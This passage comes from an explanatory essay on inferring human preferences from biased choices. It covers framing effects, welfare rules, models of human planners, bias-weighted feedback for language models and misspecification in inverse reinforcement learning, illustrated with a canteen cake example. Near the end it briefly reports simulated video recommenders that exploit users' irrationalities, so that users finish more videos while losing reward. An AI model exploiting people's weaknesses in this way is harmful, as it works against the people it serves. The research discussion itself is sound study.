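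Armstrong stresses that this isn't general scepticism about other minds. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring, as in this experiment, is a bias", would be enough to give a system a rough idea of what a preference is, which it could then refine using psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias. In his pessimistic scenario, the categories are too entangled for a few examples to suffice. He considers the anchoring bias closer in form to an ordinary taste than to many other biases, so examples of one bias may not help a system recognise the next. The system would classify the labelled cases correctly but misclassify others, and greater intelligence would not fix this, because the labels don't determine where the boundaries between the categories lie.

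Language models trained on human writing now generate explanations of choices like Ana's that resemble a colleague's, which supports the optimistic scenario, at least in familiar cases. This is consistent with the theorem, because such a model has learned to predict how people describe one another's motives, and those descriptions reflect people's assumptions. An observer who accepts the model's explanation of Ana's lunch relies on those assumptions, including any that are wrong.

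## Using choices made under different framings

To infer what people want despite the impossibility proof, an observer has to add an assumption about how people choose. Economists who study framing start with the mild assumption that the observer can trust a choice that stays the same however the options are presented. They disagree about what to do when the choice changes.

### Recording the frame along with the choice

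Salant and Rubinstein (2008) describe a choice situation as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the *frame*. A frame is anything observable that affects the choice but has no bearing on a rational assessment of the options, such as a default, the order of a list or a deadline. The function c(A, f) gives the option that the person chooses from A under f. For the simplified Ana, who always takes either cake or fruit, c({cake, fruit}, till) = cake and c({cake, fruit}, back) = fruit.

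Knowing the frame can help an observer separate preferences from attention. Suppose a shopper notices drinks in a fixed order, considers as many as she has time for, and takes the one she likes best among those. She takes coffee when she has time to consider only one drink, and tea when she has time for two. An observer who knows the frame, here the number of drinks she considered, can infer that she notices coffee first but prefers tea. An observer who knows only that she sometimes buys coffee and sometimes tea can't infer either, because, as Salant and Rubinstein show, without the frame what she notices and what she likes affect the record of her choices in exactly the same way. Even with the frame, the observer has to assume that a lack of time limits what she considers and doesn't change what she wants.

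The observer also has to decide which features of a situation belong to the options and which belong to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest imagining that someone else makes the choice on the person's behalf. Any feature that would then change is part of the frame, and the rest belong to the options. If an assistant brings Ana's lunch, the cake tastes the same, but she no longer passes the till or walks to the back, so the cake's flavour is part of the option and its position is part of the frame. Bernheim and Rangel expect people to classify features differently, and their method works with any classification.

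### A rule that never overrules a choice

Under their rule, option x is better than option y for a person only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any frame. The rule requires no theory of why people choose as they do. It never ranks options in a circle, as long as the observer knows what the person would choose from every set of options. If the person picks an option under some frame, the rule never ranks an available alternative above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this last property can rank more pairs of options.

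Anchoring limits what we can infer with the rule. Suppose a student would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after reading a low number and up to $56 after reading a high one, like the average students in the experiment by Ariely and colleagues. The student would buy the keyboard at $10 and refuse it at $60 under either frame, so by the rule it is worth more than $10 and less than $60 to them. We can't use the rule to tell whether the keyboard is worth a price between $16 and $56, because the student would buy under one frame and refuse under the other.

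The rule also can't rank Ana's lunch options, because she takes cake over fruit in one place and fruit over cake in the other. It ranks two options only when the frame doesn't reverse the choice between them, and in those cases an assistant would hardly need it.

Bouacida and Martin (2017), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, found that the rule is often more informative than this suggests. They applied it to students choosing between payment plans and to ten years of grocery purchases by single-person households, keeping only people whose own choices were inconsistent. On average, the rule narrowed each choice to about 1.3 options, where 1 would be a complete answer. But neither dataset was designed to vary the frame. The result shows that ordinary inconsistency leaves most comparisons intact, which helps little when a default or shelf position reverses the comparison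 in question.

### Counting the people whom the frame doesn't sway

We can learn more about a group of people than about Ana alone. If her original rates of 80% and 30% instead describe many customers who each come once and take either cake or fruit, then nobody has been observed under both frames. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what follows from four assumptions.

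| Assumption | In the canteen | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The frame doesn't change what people want | Customers want the same lunch wherever the cake stands | The cake by the till is fresher |
| The frame is unrelated to who is choosing | Similar customers come on both kinds of day | Staff move the cake to the till on Fridays, when a hungrier crowd comes |
| People who choose consistently choose what they want | Anyone who would take cake in either place wants cake | Some take it in both places from a habit they regret |
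| The frame pulls everyone the same way | Nobody takes cake only when it is at the back | Some avoid cake at the till because colleagues in the queue can see them |

Under these assumptions, anyone who takes cake from the back would also have taken it at the till, so 30% of customers want cake regardless. Anyone who takes fruit when the cake is by the till would also have taken fruit when it was at the back, so 20% want fruit regardless. The other 50% are swayed by the cake's position. Among the consistent customers, the share who prefer cake is therefore

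0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 60%.

Unlike a pooled rate, this figure doesn't depend on how often staff put the cake by the till. The share of all customers who prefer cake is between 30%, if everyone who was swayed prefers fruit, and 80%, if they all prefer cake.

We can also use the assumptions to infer some individual preferences. A customer who fetches cake from the back has gone against the frame, so they must want it. A customer who takes cake at the till may not want it, since only 30 of every 80 who take it there would have fetched it from the back.

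This inference assumes that the frame pulls everyone the same way. Suppose 20% of customers are contrarians who take cake only when it is at the back. The same two rates then imply that 10% always take cake, nobody always takes fruit and 70% take cake only at the till. If the observer can't rule this out, the share of all customers who want cake could be anything from 10% to 100%. Goldin and Reck point out that most people may prefer an option that most people reject under every frame. For example, if 60% of customers took cake when it was at the till and 60% took it when it was at the back, up to 80% might still want fruit, because 40% might take cake only at the till and another 40% only at the back.

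### What the swayed customers want

We can extend the 60% to everyone if being swayed has nothing to do with what a person wants. Perhaps customers take whatever is nearest when they have a meeting to get to, and people with meetings like cake as often as people without. Then 60% of the swayed customers want cake too.

The extension misleads if people resist the frame only when they care enough. Suppose most customers who prefer cake love it, while most who prefer fruit do so only slightly. The cake lovers will walk to the back for a slice, but many who prefer fruit will take cake if it is in front of them. Customers who prefer cake are then overrepresented in the consistent group. If only 20% of the swayed customers prefer cake, the observed rates are still 80% and 30%, but the share of all customers who prefer cake is 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 40%, so most prefer fruit.

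Doing the calculation separately for different kinds of customer can reduce this error. Suppose half are regulars, who take cake 70% of the time at the till and 50% at the back, and half are visitors, whose rates are 90% and 10%. Then 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of consistent regulars prefer cake, as do 0.1/0.2 = 50% of consistent visitors. Since the two groups are equally large, the estimate for everyone is about 56%. The original estimate of 60% was too high because regulars, who are harder to sway, made up most of the consistent group. The new estimate still assumes that, within each group, being swayed is unrelated to preference.

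Another way is to find something that makes people harder to sway without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck call this a *decision quality instrument* and suggest, for example, varying the time pressure. Suppose the canteen gives customers longer to choose, and the rates of choosing cake become 70% at the till and 40% at the back. Now 40% want cake regardless and 30% want fruit regardless, so the consistent group has grown from 50% to 70% of customers. The 20% who joined it are split evenly between cake and fruit, whereas 60% of the original group wanted cake. This suggests that easily swayed people are less likely to want cake, though the 30% who are still swayed might differ again.

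Goldin and Reck applied their method to the company that Madrian and Shea had studied, where participation in the pension plan rose from 49% to 86% with automatic enrolment. About 63% of employees were consistent, meaning they would make the same choice with or without automatic enrolment, and 78% of those preferred to join. Better-paid employees were more likely to be consistent and more likely to prefer joining, so the 78% may not hold for all employees.

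| Assumption about the swayed employees | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| Within each such group, people with weaker preferences are the ones swayed | 56% | 69% |

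All three point estimates imply that a clear majority want to join, so an employer could reasonably make joining the default without knowing which estimate is right. In the canteen case, it matters which assumptions are right, because different plausible ones lead to different conclusions about what the majority wants.

These estimates depend on consistent employees knowing what is good for them. This assumption has some support, since the groups least interested in joining were also the most likely to leave within two years, before they would have been entitled to keep the employer's contributions. However, young and low-paid employees may also have put too much weight on having money now. A bias that acts under both frames doesn't show up when the two are compared, so the method counts its effects as preferences.

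We could apply the same arithmetic to Ana's visits rather than to a crowd of customers. She would then want cake on 60% of the days when its position makes no difference to her. But this assumes that her preference changes from day to day, and an assistant would still have to find out which kind of day it was.

### When choices reveal the best frame for one person

Someone arranging a canteen may be able to help Ana get what she wants without knowing exactly what that is. In *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, Benkert and Netzer (2015) ask when an observer can work out the best arrangement, or frame, from her choices. They assume that the observer knows the planner, and so knows how each frame would distort each possible preference. A frame is best if, for every preference consistent with her past choices, it leads her to choose at least as well as she would under any other frame.

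In one of their examples, a person shopping online looks at the second page of results only if nothing on the first is available. Similarly, suppose a canteen has two counters, and Ana goes to the far one only if the near one has sold out. She ranks four desserts in the order cake, apple, banana, doughnut.

When apple and banana are on the near counter, her choices on days when different things have sold out show that she prefers apple to banana and cake to doughnut. When apple and doughnut are there, her choices show that she prefers apple to doughnut and cake to banana. Apple and cake must therefore be her two favourites, and staff should put both on the near counter. The observer still doesn't know which of the two she prefers, but doesn't need to, because she will compare them herself.

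Now suppose that Ana looks at the desserts in turn and takes the first that is good enough, and that both cake and apple qualify. She takes whichever comes first. Swapping the two changes her choice but doesn't reveal which she prefers, so the observer can't find the best order.

Benkert and Netzer prove that a sufficiently rich record can reveal the best frame if and only if one can reveal the preference. If the observer knows the preference, any frame that doesn't distort it is best. For the converse, suppose two preferences lead to the same behaviour under every frame. Benkert and Netzer assume that each preference has some frame that doesn't distort it, so a frame that was best for both would have to distort neither. But the two preferences would then lead to different behaviour under that frame, which contradicts the supposition. So no frame is best for both, and the record can't reveal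 which frame is best.

Sometimes the observer can't even rule out a bad frame. For example, if a person choosing between two options always accepts the default, the choices reveal only what the default was. Where learning is possible, it may require many frames. Two or three are enough in the model with two pages of results, but some other models can require as many frames as there are possible rankings, which is more than 3.6 million for ten desserts.

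So even an observer who knows the planner may be unable to infer the preference. Whether they can infer it can depend on details like whether Ana fails to look or is easily satisfied. Benkert and Netzer suggest settling these details with evidence other than choices, such as eye-tracking data.

### Treating one frame as free of error

The problem would be much simpler if people made no mistakes under some frame, because the observer could trust their choices there and ignore the rest. Removing a default and making everyone choose may sometimes provide such a frame. But other influences can't be removed, since the cake has to stand somewhere and a list has to have some order. Economists have therefore often treated choices as reliable when people understand what they are choosing instead.

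In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested this standard on choices between a sure sum and a chance of winning $30. The sure sum was $1 more than the gamble's average payout in half of the tasks and $1 less in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average would take the sure sum 50% of the time. Participants took it 74% of the time. Such caution over a few dollars might be a preference or the result of misunderstanding the gamble.

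To find out, the researchers had 666 participants fill in a table of the chances and prizes before each choice. The table stayed on the screen while they chose. About 11% of the tables contained errors. Participants took the sure sum 75% of the time when their tables were correct and 67% of the time when they were not. If we accept correct understanding as the standard, people really are cautious, and discarding the misunderstood choices barely changes the estimate. But the misunderstandings were not randomly assigned, so the people who made errors may also have had different tastes.

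The researchers then tested the standard on similar-looking tasks with no risk, in which one option was worth more. Checking the tables missed a substantial share of the wrong answers in these tasks. People can evidently know the facts and still fail to pick the better option, so some of the 75% may be mistakes too.

Two broader tests did no better. The first treats choices made with low confidence as unreliable. The second treats a pattern as a mistake if it also appears in tasks where it is certainly wrong. The tests contradicted each other, since the second classed the caution as an error and the first classed the lack of it as one. Participants often reported low confidence because the gamble might turn out badly or because they liked both options about equally, and neither reason indicates a mistake. In the second test, the matching patterns in the riskless tasks largely disappeared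 once the researchers excluded people who had mistaken those tasks for gambles.

A more basic objection is that calling a frame error-free is itself a value judgement. Bernheim and colleagues try to limit that judgement by counting only misunderstandings and failures to find the best option as errors. They doubt that anyone could prove a person's aims mistaken. If someone knows everything about the health effects of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, nobody can prove them wrong by citing more facts.

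Somebody must still decide which facts a person needs. For a gamble, the chances and prizes are an obvious choice. In the canteen, staff could label the cake with its sugar content or a description of its filling. Both would be true, but they might well push customers in opposite directions. An observer who treats either label as the full-information frame has already judged whether health or pleasure should count for more.

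The timing of a choice raises the same difficulty even when nobody lacks information. Suppose Ana ticks fruit on the order form the day before but takes cake when she is standing in front of it. Bernheim and Rangel describe how, in cases like this, some people trust the earlier choice because temptation hasn't yet interfered, while others trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard one of the choices, but only for a reason from outside the record. Without such a reason they keep both, and their rule again ranks neither lunch above the other.

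## Modelling the chooser's biases or learning them from data

Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not rank two options when a change of frame reverses the choice between them, and those are the choices where an assistant most needs guidance. To rank such options, an observer has to model why the choice changed. The observer can write down the person's biases or have a program learn them from examples. Because of the impossibility proof, both approaches need a normative assumption.

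### Writing the bias down

The logit rule allows only for random errors. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added two systematic errors, false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue nearby rewards. They model this tendency as *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures the person's impatience. Hyperbolic discounting can reverse the order of two options as both come closer, which an ordinary discount factor never does because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion at every step.

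One of their examples, with invented numbers, shows how. A walker wants lunch. A doughnut shop is four steps away, and a vegetarian café is eight steps away in another direction. A second branch of the doughnut shop is on the way to the café, five steps along. The walker values doughnuts at 10 and the café at 20, and k is 1.

| Where the walker stands | Nearer doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on the way | Café |
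|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/5 = 2.0 | 10/6 = 1.7 | 20/9 = 2.2 |
| Outside the shop on the way | 10/10 = 1.0 | 10/1 = 10 | 20/4 = 5 |

The walker sets off for the café and ends up eating doughnuts. Evans and colleagues call such a person *naive*. A *sophisticated* walker has the same weakness but foresees it, and takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

An observer can infer from the naive walk that the walker doesn't simply prefer doughnuts, since someone who did would have gone to the nearer shop. If doughnuts are worth 10 and k is 1, the café must be worth more than 18, or the walker wouldn't have set off for it, and less than 40, or the walker would have kept going. In practice the observer doesn't know any of these quantities, so the researchers' program assigns a probability to each combination of rewards, beliefs, impatience, foresight and noise, and updates all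 the probabilities together.

The program of Evans and colleagues can reach different conclusions from the standard method. In one test, a walker ate doughnuts on two days out of three and took the long way round to the café on the other. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as an error. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, because a detour makes little sense for someone who isn't worried about temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also chose the café. Given the margin of error, people may have been evenly split, so this is weak evidence that the program infers preferences as people do. But many of them didn't assume that the walker preferred the more frequent choice.

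In another experiment, people who knew nothing about the walker's beliefs wrote their own explanations of a single walk. The three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for these people and for the program. False beliefs, such as not knowing that the nearer shop was open, ranked above temptation in both cases.

The normative assumption is that the walker's preference is the undiscounted reward, 20 against 10, and that discounting is a fault. Someone else could trust the later choice instead, as with Ana's order form, and no record of walks would prove them wrong. But if choices made well in advance match those made on the spot, and nobody goes out of their way to avoid temptation, the record shows that the fault has a form other than hyperbolic discounting.

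Two rates are not enough to tell whether Ana is forgetful or tempted. If she also regularly walked round the far side of the canteen to avoid passing the till, temptation would become much more likely, since a cake lover who overlooks the back of the room has no reason to do that.

### What a known bias can reveal

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that biases can make it easier to infer what a person wants. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including noise, over-optimism and short-sightedness. In small random environments, seven of the eight had some setting at which an observer who knew the bias could infer the reward better from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses.

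Their driving example shows why. A simulated driver has to merge into traffic and has one of four possible reward functions, which differ in such things as how much the driver values speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves much the same under all four, so an observer learns almost nothing about which one it has. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges if speed matters little to it, but swings off the road to overtake if speed matters a lot. Watching this driver narrows the four possibilities to about two.

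Random errors are informative for the same reason, since under the logit rule their frequency depends on how much more the person values one option than the other.

This advantage depends on knowing the bias. When the observer wrongly treated a biased person as rational with random errors, the inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still did better than one who assumed random errors. Chan and colleagues knew each person's bias because they had simulated the people. With a real driver, an observer would have to watch for behaviour inconsistent with the assumed bias, such as braking early for an obstacle that a short-sighted driver shouldn't have considered yet.

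### Learning the planner

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, which is a reason to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Once the network imitates the person's planning, a program can search for the reward function that makes the network produce the observed behaviour.

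Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough to identify the person's rewards, because every planner-reward pair has an opposite pair that fits the behaviour equally well, so they add one of two further assumptions. The first is that the observer knows the person's reward function in some tasks. The program learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the rewards in the rest. The second is that the person is close to rational. The program first trains the planner, a neural network, on simulated people who plan perfectly, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

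A task with a known reward could settle part of the question about Ana. Suppose the canteen leaves out free £5 vouchers, which everyone wants. Ana takes one on every visit when they are by the till, but on only 37.5% of visits when they are at the back. If avoiding the walk is worth less than £5 to her, she must be failing to notice things at the back on the other visits. If she takes cake on 80% of the visits when she notices it, she should take it from the back on 0.375 × 80% = 30% of visits, which is what she does. The observer can conclude that she likes cake but often overlooks it at the back. This inference holds only if she looks for cake the same way she looks for vouchers.

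To test their methods, the researchers simulated six kinds of people moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One kind planned perfectly, two discounted hyperbolically, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each kind was simulated with and without random errors. The researchers then used each inferred reward function to plan a new route and measured how much of the possible true reward the route earned. The averages over the six kinds are as follows.

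| How the observer models the person | People without random errors | People with random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that learns the planner, assuming near-rationality | 87% | 86% | 86% |
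| Exact calculation that assumes near-rationality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner gave the best results overall, mostly because it worked whether or not people made random errors. When people made no random errors, it did no better than assuming perfect planning, even though five of the six kinds of people were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that these people usually still reached the best square, and an observer who knows where that square is needs little other information. A harder test would use a bias that kept people from reaching what they wanted.

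The last row shows another weakness. An exact calculation earned 96% with people who made no random errors, so the networks' imprecision did more harm than the biases. The researchers therefore concluded that learning a planner brought too little benefit to justify the loss of accuracy. That conclusion seems too harsh when people do make random errors, since the exact calculation did badly with them.

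Without the extra assumptions, the program learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch, and the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of what was possible. Yet for the people who planned perfectly, this version predicted moves on new grids better than any other. It got 72% right, compared with 62% and 64% for the two methods in the table that learn the planner. The exact calculation earned 98% of the possible reward with these people but predicted only 26% of their moves. Several moves are often equally good, which makes the moves hard to predict, but the order of the scores is what we would expect from the impossibility proof, since good predictions don't require the right reward function.

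An observer who relies on known rewards assumes that somebody stated them correctly. The observer can check whether the planner carries over from one task to another by holding back some of the tasks with known rewards, inferring their rewards from behaviour and comparing the two. An observer who instead assumes near-rationality cannot do this, because there are no known rewards to compare with, but can at least run the program several times, starting from a different planner each time. If the inferred rewards change with each run, they depend more on the starting planner than on the behaviour.

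### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

An observer who knows the rewards in enough tasks doesn't need a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a program on many tasks, showing it both what someone did and what the reward was, and the program learns to infer the reward directly from the behaviour. The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt at the task. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the target. On a scale where 0 means getting no closer to the goal and 1 means reaching it, a robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the behaviour or assume it is competent scored 0 or less.

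The program also handled arms that reached for the wrong place, as long as the error was consistent. In one case the arm went to the mirror image of its goal, so with labels an observer can recognise even someone who pursues the opposite of what they want. For every kind of person on the grids designed by Shah and colleagues, the program matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the inferred reward approaches the average reward among all the cases that show the same behaviour. That is the best possible guess, but it can still be wrong about an individual. Suppose the training data contain many customers with Ana's two rates. Cake is worth 1 to the 70% who want it and −1 to the 30% who would rather go without. The program estimates the reward at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the assistant brings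 cake to all of them, including the 30% who don't want it.

The guarantee also requires new people to resemble those in the training data. If the assistant moves to a canteen at a weight-loss clinic, where only 30% of people with those two rates want cake, it will keep estimating 0.4 when the correct average is −0.4. An observer can notice when new customers behave differently from the old ones, but if they behave the same way for different reasons, only new labels will reveal the change.

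The method needs many labels. The full experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In a version of the pick-up task where the demonstrations showed the arm circling a wrong point, the score fell from 0.78 with the full data to 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. When the labelled states left out places that the robot later explored, the program sometimes wrongly inferred high rewards there, and the robot learned to collect them.

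Chan and colleagues used simulated people because a simulator can supply any number of correct labels, whereas no one can read a real person's reward function off their behaviour, which is the problem the labels were supposed to solve. If experimenters labelled real behaviour with what they thought people wanted, a program could reproduce the labels perfectly and still be wrong wherever the experimenters were. The normative assumption is in the labels, so testing the program against more labels from the same source can't expose an error in that assumption.

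### Giving suspect judgements less weight

A more modest approach keeps the standard model and relies less on choices that look biased. Horter and colleagues apply it to human feedback on language models. In the standard model a single rationality coefficient, β, describes how reliably raters pick the better answer. They let it vary from one judgement to the next:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(t − D))).

D is the probability that the rater's pick reflects a cognitive bias, t is the value of D at which the program starts to treat a pick as unreliable, and s sets how abrupt that change is. Another language model, the judge, estimates D by comparing the two answers and labelling one as more biased.

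A well-known puzzle shows the effect. Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations, and people are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If three raters out of four prefer the wrong answer, a reward model trained with a fixed β learns to prefer it too. If instead t is 0.5, s is 10, and the judge puts D at 0.8 for the three wrong picks and 0.2 for the correct one, the coefficients are 0.05 for each wrong pick and 0.95 for the correct one. At the start of training, a pick influences the reward model in proportion to its coefficient, so the correct pick outweighs the three wrong ones combined by 0.95 to 0.15.

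Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training on these judgements, a language model gave the unbiased answer to 42.4% of the test questions. Training with a fixed β lowered this to about 1.7%, while training with the varying β raised it to 67.6%. When the raters preferred the biased answer five times out of six, training with the varying β still raised it, but only to 53.5%.

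These effects are large, but the test questions suited the method. Each question had a best answer according to the dataset, and the researchers assumed that the raters truly preferred that answer. This normative assumption is fair for the Linda puzzle, since few people want to be wrong about probability. For such questions, an observer can also check the judge against the correct answers. The method's gains depended on the judge's accuracy. It added over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but no more than one point for the four where the judge was right less than 55% of the time.

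Lunch choices have no list of correct answers against which to check the judge. Suppose an assistant applies the same formula to Ana, with the cake at the till on half her visits and at the back on the other half. If the judge flags taking cake at the till as giving in to temptation, those choices count for little, and the rest favour going without by more than two to one. If the judge instead flags passing up cake at the back as an oversight, the remaining choices favour cake by more than four to one. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the judge's flags determine which preference the assistant infers.

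The formula can also only reduce a choice's influence. Chan and colleagues showed that a biased choice can be highly informative to someone who knows how the bias works, and this method discards that information.

### Where normative assumptions could come from

Each of these methods needs someone to supply the normative assumption. Armstrong has looked for practical sources of such assumptions. In *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, he uses a game to show why we need these assumptions even for ordinary people with ordinary motives.

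Alice is playing the last round of a poker game against Bob. She holds four tens and can lose only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting very confidently and has just raised, so she must call or fold. She may want to win money, or she may want to go home with Bob and hope that letting him win will put him in a good mood.

| What Alice wants | She thinks her hand is better | She thinks Bob's hand is better |
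|---|---|---|
| To win money | Calls | Folds |
| To lose to Bob | Folds | Calls |

If she calls, she either wants money and expects to win or wants Bob and expects to lose. Her earlier play may not show which, since someone who wanted Bob might have played to win until then so that Bob would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. Asking her may not help either, because people have good reasons to lie about both poker and attraction.

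Readers objected that Alice's behaviour elsewhere would reveal what she wants, such as how she responds when Bob flirts or what she tells her closest friends. Armstrong concedes this in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, but says this inference relies on assumptions about how people in love behave. An agent could love Bob and still act in every situation exactly as a money-lover would. We rule that agent out because it doesn't fit our idea of a human being.

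Such assumptions can come from labelled examples of biases, which Armstrong's optimistic scenario relies on. In the experiment by Horter and colleagues, the judge tended to call the unbiased answer the biased one for some biases. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse such errors, after which the judge was right 82% of the time. In a separate test, a model that they had trained on one set of questions also did better on anchoring questions from another set, choosing the unbiased answer 44.3% of the time instead of 37.7%. So a system can apply what it has learned about anchoring to new anchoring questions. But the need for new labels for each bias fits Armstrong's worry that examples of one bias may teach a system little about another.

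Sammy Martin, a reader commenting on Armstrong's proposal, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, so that fewer labels are needed. Biases often affect the two differently. If Ana takes cake at the till but approves when a colleague's assistant brings fruit, temptation is a likely explanation. But the observer still has to assume that approval is the better guide, and people may approve of things mainly to look good.

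Labels for individual biases would also cover only part of what a system needs. Gorman and Armstrong list other kinds of assumptions, such as that moral values should outweigh tastes when the two conflict, or that a person would want to be rid of unconscious prejudices. They also include assumptions about how to extend someone's preferences to situations nobody has met before. They think writing out a full list by hand would be far too much work.

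Another source of information is people's agreement about one another. *Humans interpreting humans* proposes assuming that one person's view of what another wants, and how rational they are being, carries information about the truth. Most people agree, for example, that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans, and that someone who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. Armstrong attributes this agreement to people using the same mental machinery to understand themselves and each other. Evans and colleagues made a similar assumption when they judged their program by whether people agreed with it, though they hoped later work would find a better standard.

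One of Armstrong's critics replied that people's methods for interpreting each other are as hard to extract from behaviour as their preferences are. The critic also wouldn't want an AI system to act on an interpretation that the person making it would give up after more thought. Armstrong answered the first point by saying that once a system has learned how people interpret each other, it can apply the method to anyone. He accepted that the method is no easier to extract than preferences are, but thinks a system can do it. Disagreement among observers, or between them and the person concerned, would be a practical warning sign that an interpretation may be unreliable.

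The third source is the decision process. The impossibility proof concerns what someone does, but two programs can do the same thing in different ways. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* describes poker programs that make identical moves but have different goals, which can be found by reading the code. For humans, researchers would need to find the mental models people use and the labels of "better" and "worse" they attach to outcomes, perhaps using brain scans. The normative assumption is that those labels are what matters. The eye-tracking that Benkert and Netzer suggested could show whether Ana sees the cake at the back before walking past it.

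The same critic considered this the most promising approach but said that neuroscience is far from being able to do it, and that an observer would still have to decide which labels are the person's own. When Alice imagines what Bob wants, for example, her brain also contains a model of his labels.

### The principle of charity

Philosophers studied a version of this problem before AI researchers did. To understand a stranger who speaks an unknown language, an interpreter has to work out both what the words mean and what the stranger believes, and each depends on the other. Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s for a *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter must assume that the stranger is mostly right about the world, judged by the interpreter's own beliefs. David Lewis, replying to Davidson in 1974, extended the principle to desires. He argued that an interpreter should attribute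 to people the beliefs and desires they ought to have, given the lives they have led. He added a separate requirement that those beliefs and desires should make sense of what the people do.

In the poker game, an interpreter could use charity to infer what Alice wants. Only one pair of cards beats her hand, so a sensible player in her place would probably expect to win. If she expects to win and calls, she wants the money. This inference depends on judging what a sensible player would think, which Bob's confident betting makes harder. Charity also fails when someone acts on a false belief, which is the kind of case that interested Evans and colleagues. An interpreter who assumes that a walker knows about the nearer doughnut shop will look for some other reason why the walker didn't go there.

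Shah and colleagues' assumption of near-rationality resembles Lewis's second requirement because, under both, a person's behaviour must make sense given what they want. The assumption doesn't by itself limit what the person may want, but Lewis's first requirement does, and so do people's shared ideas about one another. Davidson thought that we must be charitable to treat someone as having beliefs at all. Armstrong takes a similar view of values when he says that how people read each other is part of what defines values. If he is right, there is no deeper fact about Ana for a well-informed and charitable observer to miss. Armstrong's critic thinks there is such a fact, and so wanted to allow for the possibility that everyone has been wrong.

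### Language models as a source of assumptions

Language models could supply these shared ideas with little effort, since their explanations of people's choices already reflect them. Horter and colleagues already use a language model in this way, and their stronger judge, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, identified the more biased of two answers 98% of the time on a set of questions developed with a psychologist. However, recognising a textbook error is easier than judging what someone wants, and the researchers compared the judge's answers with the dataset's labels, not with people's judgements. Researchers could test this more directly by showing language models and people the same behaviour, such as the walker's three lunches, and comparing how often each infers a preference for the café.

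Even a model that matched human judgment would be risky, because a system with accurate information about someone's weaknesses can exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated video recommenders that had full information about their users' preferences and irrationalities. One recommended the videos that users were most likely to finish. Users finished 77% of them but lost about 2.4 points of reward per recommendation, because they would have been better off doing something else. Another recommended the videos that best matched what users wanted. Users finished only about 46% of these but gained about 3 points per recommendation.

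## How much error in the model of the chooser the inference survives

An observer's behavioural model always differs somewhat from the person's real planner, a difference called *misspecification*. If small differences caused only small errors in the inferred reward, observers could approach the right answer by gradually improving their models. But if a tiny difference could reverse the inferred preference, they would need a perfect model. Researchers have proved results in both directions, and which applies depends on how we measure the error and how many reward functions the observer considers.

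### Data from one planner, inference with another

Suppose Ana has the reward function R\* and the planner g, so the observer sees the policy g(R\*). The observer assumes a different planner, f, and looks for a reward function R_h that satisfies

f(R_h) = g(R\*).

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked when R_h is sure to have the same best policies as R\*, or to rank all policies in the same order. Those standards treat a slight error and a disastrous one alike. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) instead measures the distance between the two reward functions. It defines f as *ε-robust* to g if the distance is never more than ε, whatever the person wants. The definition also requires that the same limit hold when the model is correct, and that g never produce behaviour that is impossible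 under f.

This is a worst-case standard, since a single reward function that leads the observer astray is enough to fail it.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

We can predict little about what an assistant would do from the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, even though it is the obvious measure. Suppose Ana's rewards for cake, fruit and no lunch are 1, 0 and −1.

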